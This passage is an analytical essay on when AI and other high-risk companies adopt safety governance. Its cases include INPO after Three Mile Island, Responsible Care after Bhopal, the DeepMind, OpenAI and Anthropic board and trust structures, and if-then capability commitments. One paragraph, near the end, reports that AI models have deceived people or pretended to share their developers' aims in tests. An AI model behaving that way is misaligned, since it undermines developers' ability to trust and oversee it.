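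The timing also depends on the liability rule. Suppose the law accepts governance as proper care, so a company with governance owes nothing after a failure. If W consists entirely of compensation, adopting governance saves the company all of p·W instead of half, so the company adopts it after 2.3 years instead of 3.3.

### What the model leaves out

Some founders care about people outside the company. If a founder weighed outsiders' losses a tenth as heavily as the company's own, the company would adopt formal safety governance after 2.4 years. Even this modest concern shortens the delay, though it does not come close to removing it.

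Reputation can shift the timing in the same direction. A company cannot lose more than its whole value in a disaster, but bad publicity can make even a small incident expensive, and managers who fear it may act sooner. Rivals may also suffer part of the damage, because the public often blames an industry for one company's actions.

Competition makes the delay longer. Suppose governance slows the company's releases, so rivals take $450 million a year of its profit. The company's cost rises to $500 million a year and it waits 6.6 years. Profit that moves from one company to another is mostly not a loss to society, so the best date for society hardly changes. But if those rivals are more careless, the company's restraint may protect fewer people than it does in the model.

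The model also assumes that governance works. If adoption is only symbolic, r is zero and adopting earlier does not help. The value of r may also change over time. Rules that a company writes before anyone has seen its technology fail may guard against the wrong dangers, in which case waiting would have some benefit.

### Learning from errors

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, defended this kind of waiting in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, trying to prevent harm before it occurs, with resilience, the ability to recover from harm and learn from it. He argued that people cannot foresee most of the ways a new technology will go wrong, and that they find out by using it. A rule that forbids any trial until someone has proved it safe stops that learning. In his view, it also blocks the safety that new technology can bring, since a risky drug or machine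 may replace something worse, and money spent guarding against imagined dangers cannot be spent on real ones.

Safety rules can also cause harm. An article on nuclear power in the policy magazine Regulation (1987) gave several examples. Security checks can delay experts who need to enter a plant during an accident, as happened at Three Mile Island. Welding codes require workers to redo welds that contain even tiny voids, and the repair can weaken the steel. Restraints installed to stop a burst pipe from whipping around may make the system bind in normal use. In the model, a rule like this would have a negative r.

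Wildavsky accepted anticipation where people understand a danger well and can predict it. His case for trial and error rests on small steps whose errors stay limited, and he did not recommend learning from catastrophes. His argument therefore has little bearing on a technology whose first serious error could kill thousands of people.

Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley studied organisations whose failures could harm outsiders, including air traffic control, US Navy aircraft carriers and a nuclear power station. All of them do dangerous work with very few disasters, and researchers call them high-reliability organisations. In a 1991 article, La Porte and Paula Consolini argued that such organisations cannot rely on trial and error for their worst failures, because after one they might not get another try. They train constantly, keep backups for people as well as machines, let those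 closest to a problem take charge in an emergency, and reward staff who report their own mistakes.

These organisations still learn from error, but they do so through drills and small mistakes. The disagreement with Wildavsky is therefore mainly about what to do before a first serious accident, when nobody can be sure it will be small.

The Berkeley team chose organisations with good records, so its research could not show how many others had the same habits and failed anyway. Navies and air traffic controllers also face no rival that gains customers by being less careful. After Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some technologies small faults combine in unexpected ways and spread too fast to stop, so some accidents are inevitable however well people organise.

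*Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) tried to connect the two theories through a system for reporting and acting on incidents of every size. Cooke noted that there were warning signs before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and that nobody dealt with them effectively. Whether organisations can learn enough from small failures to avoid large ones is partly a question of fact, and airlines and space agencies have kept good enough records to help answer it.

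### What airlines and launch organisations learned from accidents

In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied 310 US commercial airlines that had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. Under US rules, an accident involves death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, while an incident is a lesser event that affects or could affect safety. They sorted the causes in official investigation reports into 23 categories and tested whether an airline's experience over the previous three years predicted its rate of accidents and incidents. They controlled for the airline's size, age and profits, among other factors.

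Airlines with more past accidents and incidents had lower rates afterwards. Some of that improvement may be luck, since an airline tends to do better after a few unusually bad years regardless of what it learns. Airlines whose past events had more varied causes also had lower rates. A typical increase in variety went with 0.88 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with an average rate of about four.

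An airline executive told Haunschild and Sullivan how accidents with different causes can help an airline learn. The executive's airline had two accidents in one year that seemed unrelated. A pilot took off without removing ice from the plane, and a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on the engines, which then lost their oil in flight. After a single accident, the airline could have blamed the pilot or the mechanics and stopped there. Having two accidents led it to find a shared cause, a culture that pressured everyone to leave on time.

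Varied accident causes mainly helped airlines with few types of aircraft. Airlines with mixed fleets seemed to learn more from other airlines' experience and from better technology. But airlines do not always apply what others have learned. British Airways recommended changes to Concorde's water deflector in 1995, and investigators of the 2000 Concorde crash found that Air France had not made them.

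Airlines have many small failures to learn from. The nine largest averaged 3.1 accidents and 18 serious incidents a year between 1986 and 1996, but fatal accidents happened only about once per three million flights. These conditions are close to the ones Wildavsky's argument requires.

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai tested whether organisations that launch satellites and spacecraft learn more from failure or from success. They studied more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. Madsen and Desai estimated that, after one year, an organisation still had 89% of what it had learned from a failure, but only 34% of what it had learned from a success.

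This is good evidence that organisations can learn from disaster, but it comes from those that survived. SpaceX almost went under. WBHM's *Failure is an option. Here’s why some new space ventures go sideways* recounts that the company's first rocket, Falcon 1, failed three times, and that Elon Musk warned of bankruptcy if it did not succeed. The fourth attempt worked. SpaceX was risking mostly its own money, and where outsiders have little to lose, E is close to zero and the company's best date for adopting safeguards is close to society's.

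Launch organisations were poor at learning from near misses. A piece of insulation broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during a launch in 2002 and damaged one of its boosters, but the mission succeeded and NASA investigated very little. On a later launch, insulation broke off Columbia, and the damage destroyed the shuttle and killed its crew of seven. NASA suspended flights, and a major investigation recommended 29 changes. In the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai attributed the different responses to NASA counting the first flight as a success and the second as a failure. He advised organisations to study near misses and small failures instead of waiting for large ones.

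The airlines did better than NASA with less serious events. When Haunschild and Sullivan analysed incidents separately from accidents, they found that airlines with more varied experience of incidents went on to have fewer of them. A likely reason for the difference is that US aviation has official reports on such events, whereas NASA could decide for itself that the Atlantis damage did not matter. A company may therefore learn little from an AI failure that hurts nobody, such as the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, unless someone has to investigate it.

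### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The US nuclear industry changed its safety governance after an accident that did little physical harm to outsiders. In March 1979, equipment failures, design problems and human error contributed to the partial meltdown of a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, but most of the radiation stayed inside.

Until then, US reactors had run for 400 reactor-years without a major event, according to Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, a presentation by a former nuclear executive. That record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If the true risk had been one major accident in every 133 reactor-years, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none in 400. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have a major accident about every 16 months.

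The industry had also missed a warning. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, notes that the Davis-Besse plant had essentially the same failure 18 months earlier. As with Atlantis and Columbia, people could have learned from the first event but didn't until the second.

A presidential commission investigated Three Mile Island and concluded that obeying government rules was not enough to make a plant safe. Pate's *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis* quotes the commission's advice that the industry should also set and enforce its own standards. The companies that ran the plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, to do this. INPO evaluates plants, supports training, analyses events and helps companies fix problems.

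INPO is a clear case of reactive adoption, and the nuclear industry formed it quickly after the Three Mile Island accident. Wallace says industry leaders did so within six months, while Public Utilities Fortnightly's *We Need an INPO for Wildfires* (2025) dates its start to December 1979, about nine months after the accident. The companies had a strong financial reason to hurry. By Wallace's count, about 100 planned plants were cancelled after the accident and the industry went 32 years without a new licence. Most of the companies this hurt had nothing to do with the accident.

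Each company had reason to care how the others ran their plants, because another accident anywhere could ruin all of them. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* takes its title from this shared risk. The book, based on more than a hundred interviews, describes appalling safety practices before the accident and a later transformation in which INPO played a central part. In the model's terms, the whole industry learned from the accident that W was much larger than it had thought.

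Fear of a shared disaster does not stop an individual company from leaving the effort to others. INPO could also put pressure on such a company by passing its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses plants. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and report that INPO passed on its findings twice. In one of those cases, the NRC carried out its own inspection and ordered a shutdown.

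INPO's scheme was also easier to run because it had fewer companies to oversee than the chemical industry's programme, and because government regulation limited competition among those companies. A careful company therefore had less reason to fear losing customers to a careless one. Frontier AI developers are also few, but they compete hard.

It is hard to say how much safer INPO made the plants. The whole industry took part, so Rees had no comparison group, and companies were also responding to stricter regulation and their own fright. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives much of the credit for any safety culture to the public scrutiny that followed the accident and to protesters who learned enough engineering and law to find faults in particular plants.

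INPO's power also depends on the regulator behind it, the NRC. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) accused the NRC of favouring the industry and leaving some "high priority" safety issues open for nearly 20 years. Devanney repeats a story from the manager of a university research reactor, who used to plant an obvious but harmless error in his paperwork before NRC inspections. The inspector would find it, the manager would apologise, and both would be satisfied. He worried much more about his insurer's inspectors. This is only an anecdote, but it describes the case in which insurance works well because the insurer can see how careful its customer is.

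A body that an industry creates after an accident can let newer companies adopt formal safety governance early. TerraPower was the first advanced reactor company to join INPO, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*. The company can use lessons from Three Mile Island without having an accident of its own.

### The chemical industry after Bhopal

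In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Trial and error was a useless way for people living nearby to learn about the plant's dangers.

The US chemical industry's main collective response came almost five years later. In October 1989 its largest trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join. The association was worried about public opinion as well as safety. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations have adopted environmental codes only in industries that the public sees as untrustworthy, dangerous or lacking self-control.

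The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices covering matters such as pollution, emergency planning and worker safety. The codes required companies to carry out certain activities but didn't specify what results they had to achieve. For example, a company had to have a waste-reduction programme but could choose its own target. According to King and Lenox, it could have met that requirement by using less paper in its offices.

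The checks were weak too. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel members that persistently broke the rules, but had never expelled any when King and Lenox wrote. Competition law also made it risky for companies to punish each other.

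| | INPO | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Bhopal, December 1984, and falling public trust |
| Start | December 1979 | October 1989 |
| Who assessed members | INPO | The members themselves |
| Strongest pressure on a member | A report to the NRC, which could shut a plant | Expulsion, which the association had not used |

King and Lenox tested the Responsible Care programme with government data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, 130 of which took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. Then they compared each facility's emissions with those expected from a facility of its size in the same branch of the industry.

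Companies that joined tended to be larger and better known, and they polluted more than others in the same sector. After the programme began, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. No test showed that membership led to faster improvement.

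The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention toward companies outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so appeared dirtier than they were. They measured routine pollution because accidents like Bhopal are too rare to show which companies are improving. Responsible Care could have reduced the risk of another such accident without affecting these figures.

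The results were probably poor because companies could gain from membership without doing the work. Dirty companies had more to gain, since membership made them harder to tell apart from clean ones. After an accident, a member might also cite the programme as evidence that it had not been negligent. Under a negligence rule, this could reverse the incentive to take care. If a court would accept an empty programme costing $1 million a year as proper care, the company in the model would adopt it immediately, because it would save $10 million in expected compensation in year 0. Outsiders would be no safer. Early adoption can therefore be a sign that a rule is cheap and protects the company from blame.

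Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, a study for Australia's Criminology Research Council, also found that Responsible Care suffered from collective action problems, in which each company is tempted to leave the effort to the rest. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, argues that these problems arise because the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Nuclear companies faced the same temptation, but one that gave in risked losing the use of its plant, while a chemical company risked at most losing its membership of a trade association.

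The two cases show that adopting rules after a failure can have very different results, but they cannot prove that enforcement made the difference, because the industries also differed in size, competition and regulation. Startups that wrote rules after a failure tended to perform badly, but INPO was also a response to a failure, and on Rees's account it worked. Andrew King says in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline their members, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

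Responsible Care later moved in that direction. By 2002 the industry had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Companies could call themselves members from 1989, about 13 years before they had to let an outsider verify even their security work.

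## Ownership and board structures that founders set up early

A regulator backed the nuclear industry's safety rules, but the chemical industry's Responsible Care program went years without comparable pressure. Some AI founders tried to create similar pressure inside their companies by deciding, while the companies were still small, who would elect the directors.

Shareholders normally elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive, so whoever controls the election has some influence over how the company is run. In the earlier model, a founder who gave some weight to outsiders' losses adopted safety governance sooner. But founders retire, quarrel, or sell their shares to people who care less about outsiders. They can try to make their concern for outsiders last after they leave by writing it into the company's charter.

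### Bargaining power before the money arrives

Founders have the most bargaining power before they have raised much money. Suppose a company's founders want an independent trust to elect most of its directors, and investors think that shares without control are worth 10% less. If the company is worth $10 million and the founders own all of it, the rule costs them $1 million. Ten years later, the company is worth $10 billion and outsiders own 60% of it. Adopting the same rule would now cost shareholders $1 billion. Outside shareholders would bear $600 million of that, and they have enough votes to block the rule.

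Investors who arrive after the rule is in place have less reason to complain, because they know the terms and can offer a lower price. The founders therefore pay for the rule each time they raise money. Before Anthropic's listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors could discount the stock because the company is a public benefit corporation.

Companies can adopt some structures after they go public. Veeva Systems, a software company, went public in 2013 with a conventional structure and became a public benefit corporation in 2021, according to the news report *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. The change gives directors more freedom, but shareholders keep their votes, and it matters most in rare decisions such as takeovers. Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, gave the example of Twitter. Its directors might have distrusted Elon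 Musk as an owner, but he offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered the public's interests. Shareholders lose much more under a rule that lets someone else elect the directors, so they are less likely to accept one at a late stage.

The case against settling control early is that founders know least about the company's future at that stage. They cannot tell how much money the company will need, who will supply it, or how rich the staff will become. Wildavsky's objection to anticipation applies to company charters too. Making a charter hard to amend preserves the founders' mistakes, but making it easy to amend may let the first large investor who objects change it.

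Founder control can also shut out people who want more safety. Mark Zuckerberg's special shares give him a majority of the votes at Meta. The company spent years resisting shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at annual meetings, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

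### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind's founders, who started the company in London in 2010, tried to secure safety terms when they sold it to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. They asked for an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology, and Google agreed. In 2019 The Economist's *1843* magazine reported that the two sides had signed an agreement giving this board legal control over any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind built. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

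Google never published a list of the board's members. *Supremacy* (2024), Parmy Olson's history of DeepMind and OpenAI, describes a 2015 meeting at SpaceX's headquarters, after which Google let the board lapse. A few months later, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, helped found OpenAI, a direct competitor.

DeepMind's founders spent the next several years asking for more independence. According to a May 2021 Wall Street Journal report, they wanted a legal structure like a non-profit's because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. By then DeepMind depended on its owner for money and computing power, and Google's parent company had recently written off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory to form Google DeepMind.

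DeepMind's founders had bargaining power in early 2014, but they used it to get Google to promise an ethics board. After the sale, Google owned the shares, paid the staff and could decide whether the board met. Google would have found it harder to ignore an outsider's right to elect some of DeepMind's directors, but it might have refused to buy the company on those terms.

### OpenAI from charity to public benefit corporation

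OpenAI's founders avoided the problem of a powerful owner by setting it up as a non-profit in December 2015, with pledges of $1 billion from Musk, Sam Altman and others. A non-profit has no shareholders, so no investor could press the directors for profit, and the directors chose their own successors. But OpenAI also couldn't sell shares to raise money when it needed more computers.

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter declaring that its primary duty was to humanity. In the most unusual clause, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. Under the charter, a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years, but no one was named to judge when a rival had reached that point. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president for research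 and now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote most of the charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

By March 2019 OpenAI's leaders expected to need billions of dollars, far more than they thought donors would give, so they created a for-profit subsidiary and put the non-profit's board in charge of it. Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

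These investors knew the terms. The subsidiary's operating agreement stated that the duty to the mission came before any duty to make a profit, and that investors would be wise to think of their money as something like a donation.

The board used its main power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive. It gave little explanation beyond saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with directors. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

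The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the cause was a breakdown in trust between Altman and the previous directors, not concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. They had acted quickly, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond.

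OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the people who commissioned it had been appointed under the settlement that brought Altman back. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, said in 2024 that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Her account is compatible with the review's main finding. Directors cannot oversee safety properly if they cannot trust what the chief executive tells them about it, even if they have no particular dangerous product in mind.

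Nobody seriously disputed the board's legal right to dismiss Altman, but its position was weak because most of OpenAI's value lay in its staff, who could leave, and in computing power that Microsoft supplied. The 2015 structure had protected directors from shareholders, and employees had no financial stake in the venture until the 2019 subsidiary gave them one. By November 2023 many employees were about to sell some of their holdings in a deal that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. Some of them probably signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman, or because nobody had given them a convincing reason for his removal. The board might have kept more of the staff on its side if it had prepared its case and explained it.

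Empty seats also affected the outcome. Three of the board's nine directors had left earlier in 2023 and the board had not replaced them, so only six remained. Four votes were enough to remove Altman, but a full board would have needed five.

New investors posed the next challenge to the structure. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who, according to press reports, could ask for their money back if it did not convert to a more conventional company within two years. In 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. These investors also knew the terms when they bought in, but made their funding conditional on changing them. The advantage of settling control early may therefore last only until the company needs more money than investors will provide on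 the old terms. Frontier developers reach that point more often than most startups because their models cost so much to train.

OpenAI's first restructuring plan, announced in December 2024, would have ended the non-profit's control and left it mainly to distribute charitable grants. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI decided to keep the non-profit in control. In October 2025 its business became a public benefit corporation without the old cap on investors' returns. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company's shares. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the foundation can still appoint and remove every director of the business, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release.

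The non-profit kept this power largely because the founders had set OpenAI up as a charity ten years earlier. A charity's assets must be used for its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general can go to court to enforce this. An ordinary company that wanted to rewrite its charter in 2025 would have needed only the agreement of its directors and shareholders. The attorneys general gave OpenAI's structure the backing of an outside authority, as the NRC did for INPO, while DeepMind's founders had no such backing.

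The foundation's formal control may still be weak in practice, because many of its directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, but that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who heads the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, sit only on the foundation's board, though Christiano attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

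### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI. They set up the company in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. Willison (2026) quotes its first certificate of incorporation, which gave the company's purpose as developing AI responsibly for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit.

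Anthropic's founders did not think public benefit corporation status was enough. As the company explained when it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, this status allows directors to consider the public, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic was concerned about harm to the general public, which, unlike customers and suppliers, cannot bargain with a company over the effects of its actions.

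The investment documents for Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021, already provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the two years between, Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses in the plan. When its Series C round closed in May 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T, a class of stock that only the Long-Term Benefit Trust can hold. The amendment also gave the new investors a board seat.

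Morley, Berger and Simmerman helped draft the design of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as the company's outside lawyers, and they describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic chose the first five trustees, and the trustees would choose their own successors after consulting the company. Trustees would serve one-year terms so that their colleagues could regularly reconsider them. They could request any information they reasonably needed, but Anthropic could withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets.

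The Trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three. According to the 2024 post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* by Zach Stein-Perlman, who obtained the document from the state of Delaware, the Trust would gain the power to elect a third director on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever was earlier.

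Anthropic gave two reasons for the gradual start. It could correct mistakes in an untried design, and it thought a young company works best with few people to consult, while checks matter more as its effects on society grow. The argument is sensible, but the schedule depends on the company's age and funding, not on what its models can do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025, the Trust had elected no more than two of the five directors.

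### How slowly the Trust filled its seats

The Trust had a right to one board seat in 2023, but its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined only in May 2024, a year after Anthropic created the Class T stock. By then two of the original trustees had left, Jason Matheny in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. When Stein-Perlman wrote his post later that year, the Trust had not replaced either trustee and had left a second board seat empty.

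The Trust appointed its second director, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, in May 2025, and its third and fourth, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, in 2026. It may have had the right to appoint a majority well before then. Anthropic had raised about $7 billion by the end of 2023, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. If the board formally recognised the $6 billion milestone in 2024, the Trust could have elected a third director by August 2025. But the date depended on the board's finding, and some of the money raised may not have counted toward the total.

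Kreps resigned in May 2026. The Trust had not replaced him by 7 October, when the pseudonymous writer loops described the board in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026). The board then had six members and one vacant seat. The Trust had chosen three of the members, and the other three were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and a director elected by investors. If they split evenly, the chief executive could break the tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The Trust had therefore lost its majority while Anthropic was preparing for the largest stock market listing in history.

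The trustees were quicker to add new trustees before the listing. Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, joined them on 21 October, five days before Anthropic published its prospectus, according to CNA. The other trustees included Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert.

Good candidates without conflicts of interest are hard to find, and trustees may influence a company through private advice, so this doesn't prove that the Trust was ineffective. But empty seats provide little protection, even if founders created the structure early.

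### Who can change the Trust

Anthropic wanted a structure that nobody could easily undo, but it also expected to have made mistakes. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to amend the Trust's powers:

- the trustees and shareholders agree;
- the trustees and directors agree, which was possible only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board;
- a large enough majority of shareholders votes for the change, with or without the trustees' consent.

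The third route is what Anthropic calls a failsafe. It protects shareholders if the trustees behave badly, but it could also let shareholders remove trustees who were doing what the founders intended. The shareholder majority needed to use it rises over time. In an earlier post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman objected that nobody could judge the failsafe without knowing how large that majority had to be, or how few investors could form it.

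The certificate partly reassured him. Under the 2024 version, a charter amendment affecting the Trust also needed votes from at least 75% of the board. On a board of five, that means four directors, so three directors chosen by the Trust could block an amendment. But loops found nothing in the September 2026 version that would let other shareholders override the Trust, and inferred that this failsafe must be in the separate trust agreement. Anthropic had not published that agreement, or another contract that might limit how the Trust chooses directors.

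### Terms at the stock market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at $83 each, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. The company had earlier proposed a range of $70 to $78. Investors may have discounted the stock because they would not control the company, but they still paid more than Anthropic had first asked. Nobody knows how much they would have paid for the same business with ordinary voting rights.

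The prospectus describes five classes of stock, according to NDTV Profit's summary. Three of them, Classes T, F and E, carry votes but no share of the profits.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | Founder LLC, a company made up of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, including the election of the other directors |
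| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on limited matters |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires it |
| A | Public investors | One vote per share |

Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) argues that public shareholders will have no voice in how the company is run. Class A shares do carry 49.9% of general votes, but they can never outvote Class F. The seven founders decide by majority how to use their single Class F share, so any four of them control it. Based on figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the founders together also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares. Those were worth about $141 billion at the listing price, or roughly 9% of the company.

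According to most reports of the prospectus, the Trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, compiled partly with AI from other outlets' reports, says the Trust elects three directors outright but only nominates the seventh, whom nobody can appoint or remove without the consent of the board's nominating committee. Co-founder Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the Trust's power over the board. If Head Topics is right about the seventh director, the founders have some influence over who fills the seat that gives the Trust its majority.

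Anthropic's founders chose this arrangement with a crisis like OpenAI's in mind. The trustees cannot fire the chief executive or any other employee. They would have to elect directors willing to do it, and those directors, unlike OpenAI's in 2023, also have duties to shareholders. TIME reported that during the OpenAI crisis, Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked with the company while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that she could see it happening there too.

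The extra step makes a sudden dismissal less likely, but it does not fix the reason OpenAI's board failed, which was that it had enough votes but could not keep the staff. Anthropic's employees also own stock that would lose value in a crisis, and most of them joined a company that the founders run. Class N keeps business partners from voting, but Microsoft influenced OpenAI without a vote, through its money, its computers and its offer to hire all the staff. Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so its suppliers could put it under similar pressure.

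A more ordinary conflict might concern whether to release one dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had found nothing in the prospectus that expressly gives that decision to the board. The Trust's majority would then matter only if the directors heard about the problem in time and chose to step in. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" who serve as trustees.

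Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. That may protect the mission from investors, but it gives outsiders little extra protection if the founders' judgment fails.

Once most of the founders have left and their Class F share disappears, the Trust will keep its power over most board seats, but the founders will no longer control the election of the other directors. The board will also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic at that point but thinks its members look better suited to general corporate governance than to AI safety. Christiano, the technical safety researcher among the first five trustees, now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

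## Safety rules that take effect when models reach set capabilities

A company's ownership structure determines who chooses the directors, but it gives them little guidance about any particular model. Safety policies provide that guidance by tying safeguards to capability thresholds. The company decides what each threshold will require while the danger is still hypothetical, and bears most of the burden later.

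### Agreeing on conditions while disagreeing about dates

Researchers call rules of this kind if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His example is a model that could give a malicious amateur a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. If a model has that ability, its developer may offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting that help, and must store the model's weights where terrorists are very unlikely to steal them. Secure storage matters because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

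A developer that cannot meet both conditions must not release or even keep the model. In practice, it would probably have to pause development when its models showed signs of approaching the set capability.

Karnofsky argued that people who disagree about when the danger will come can still accept such a rule. Someone who expects dangerous models next year thinks it will bring safeguards soon, while someone who expects them in 30 years, or never, thinks it will require little more than some testing. The rule also helps a company plan. If its managers expect a model to reach the threshold in two years, they know roughly when the security team has to be ready. Anthropic said that several of its teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of meeting its rule in time.

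This compromise depends on the two sides expecting different burdens from the rules. When a model nears the threshold, people who thought the rules would never burden them find out they were wrong, which gives them a reason to reopen the agreement.

They may also stop seeing the condition as alarming. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines a rule written in 2020 that would pause AI development if models seemed to deceive people or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, and the essay concludes that companies should pause now, as they would have promised to then. Such a rule might have been too strict, since a model that deceives someone in a contrived test may not be dangerous. But people who have grown used to this behaviour are poorly placed to judge that.

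### One rule from threshold to release

Suppose Anthropic has trained a new Claude model that is significantly more capable than any it has released. The first threshold in its current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, is the one described earlier for chemical and biological weapons.

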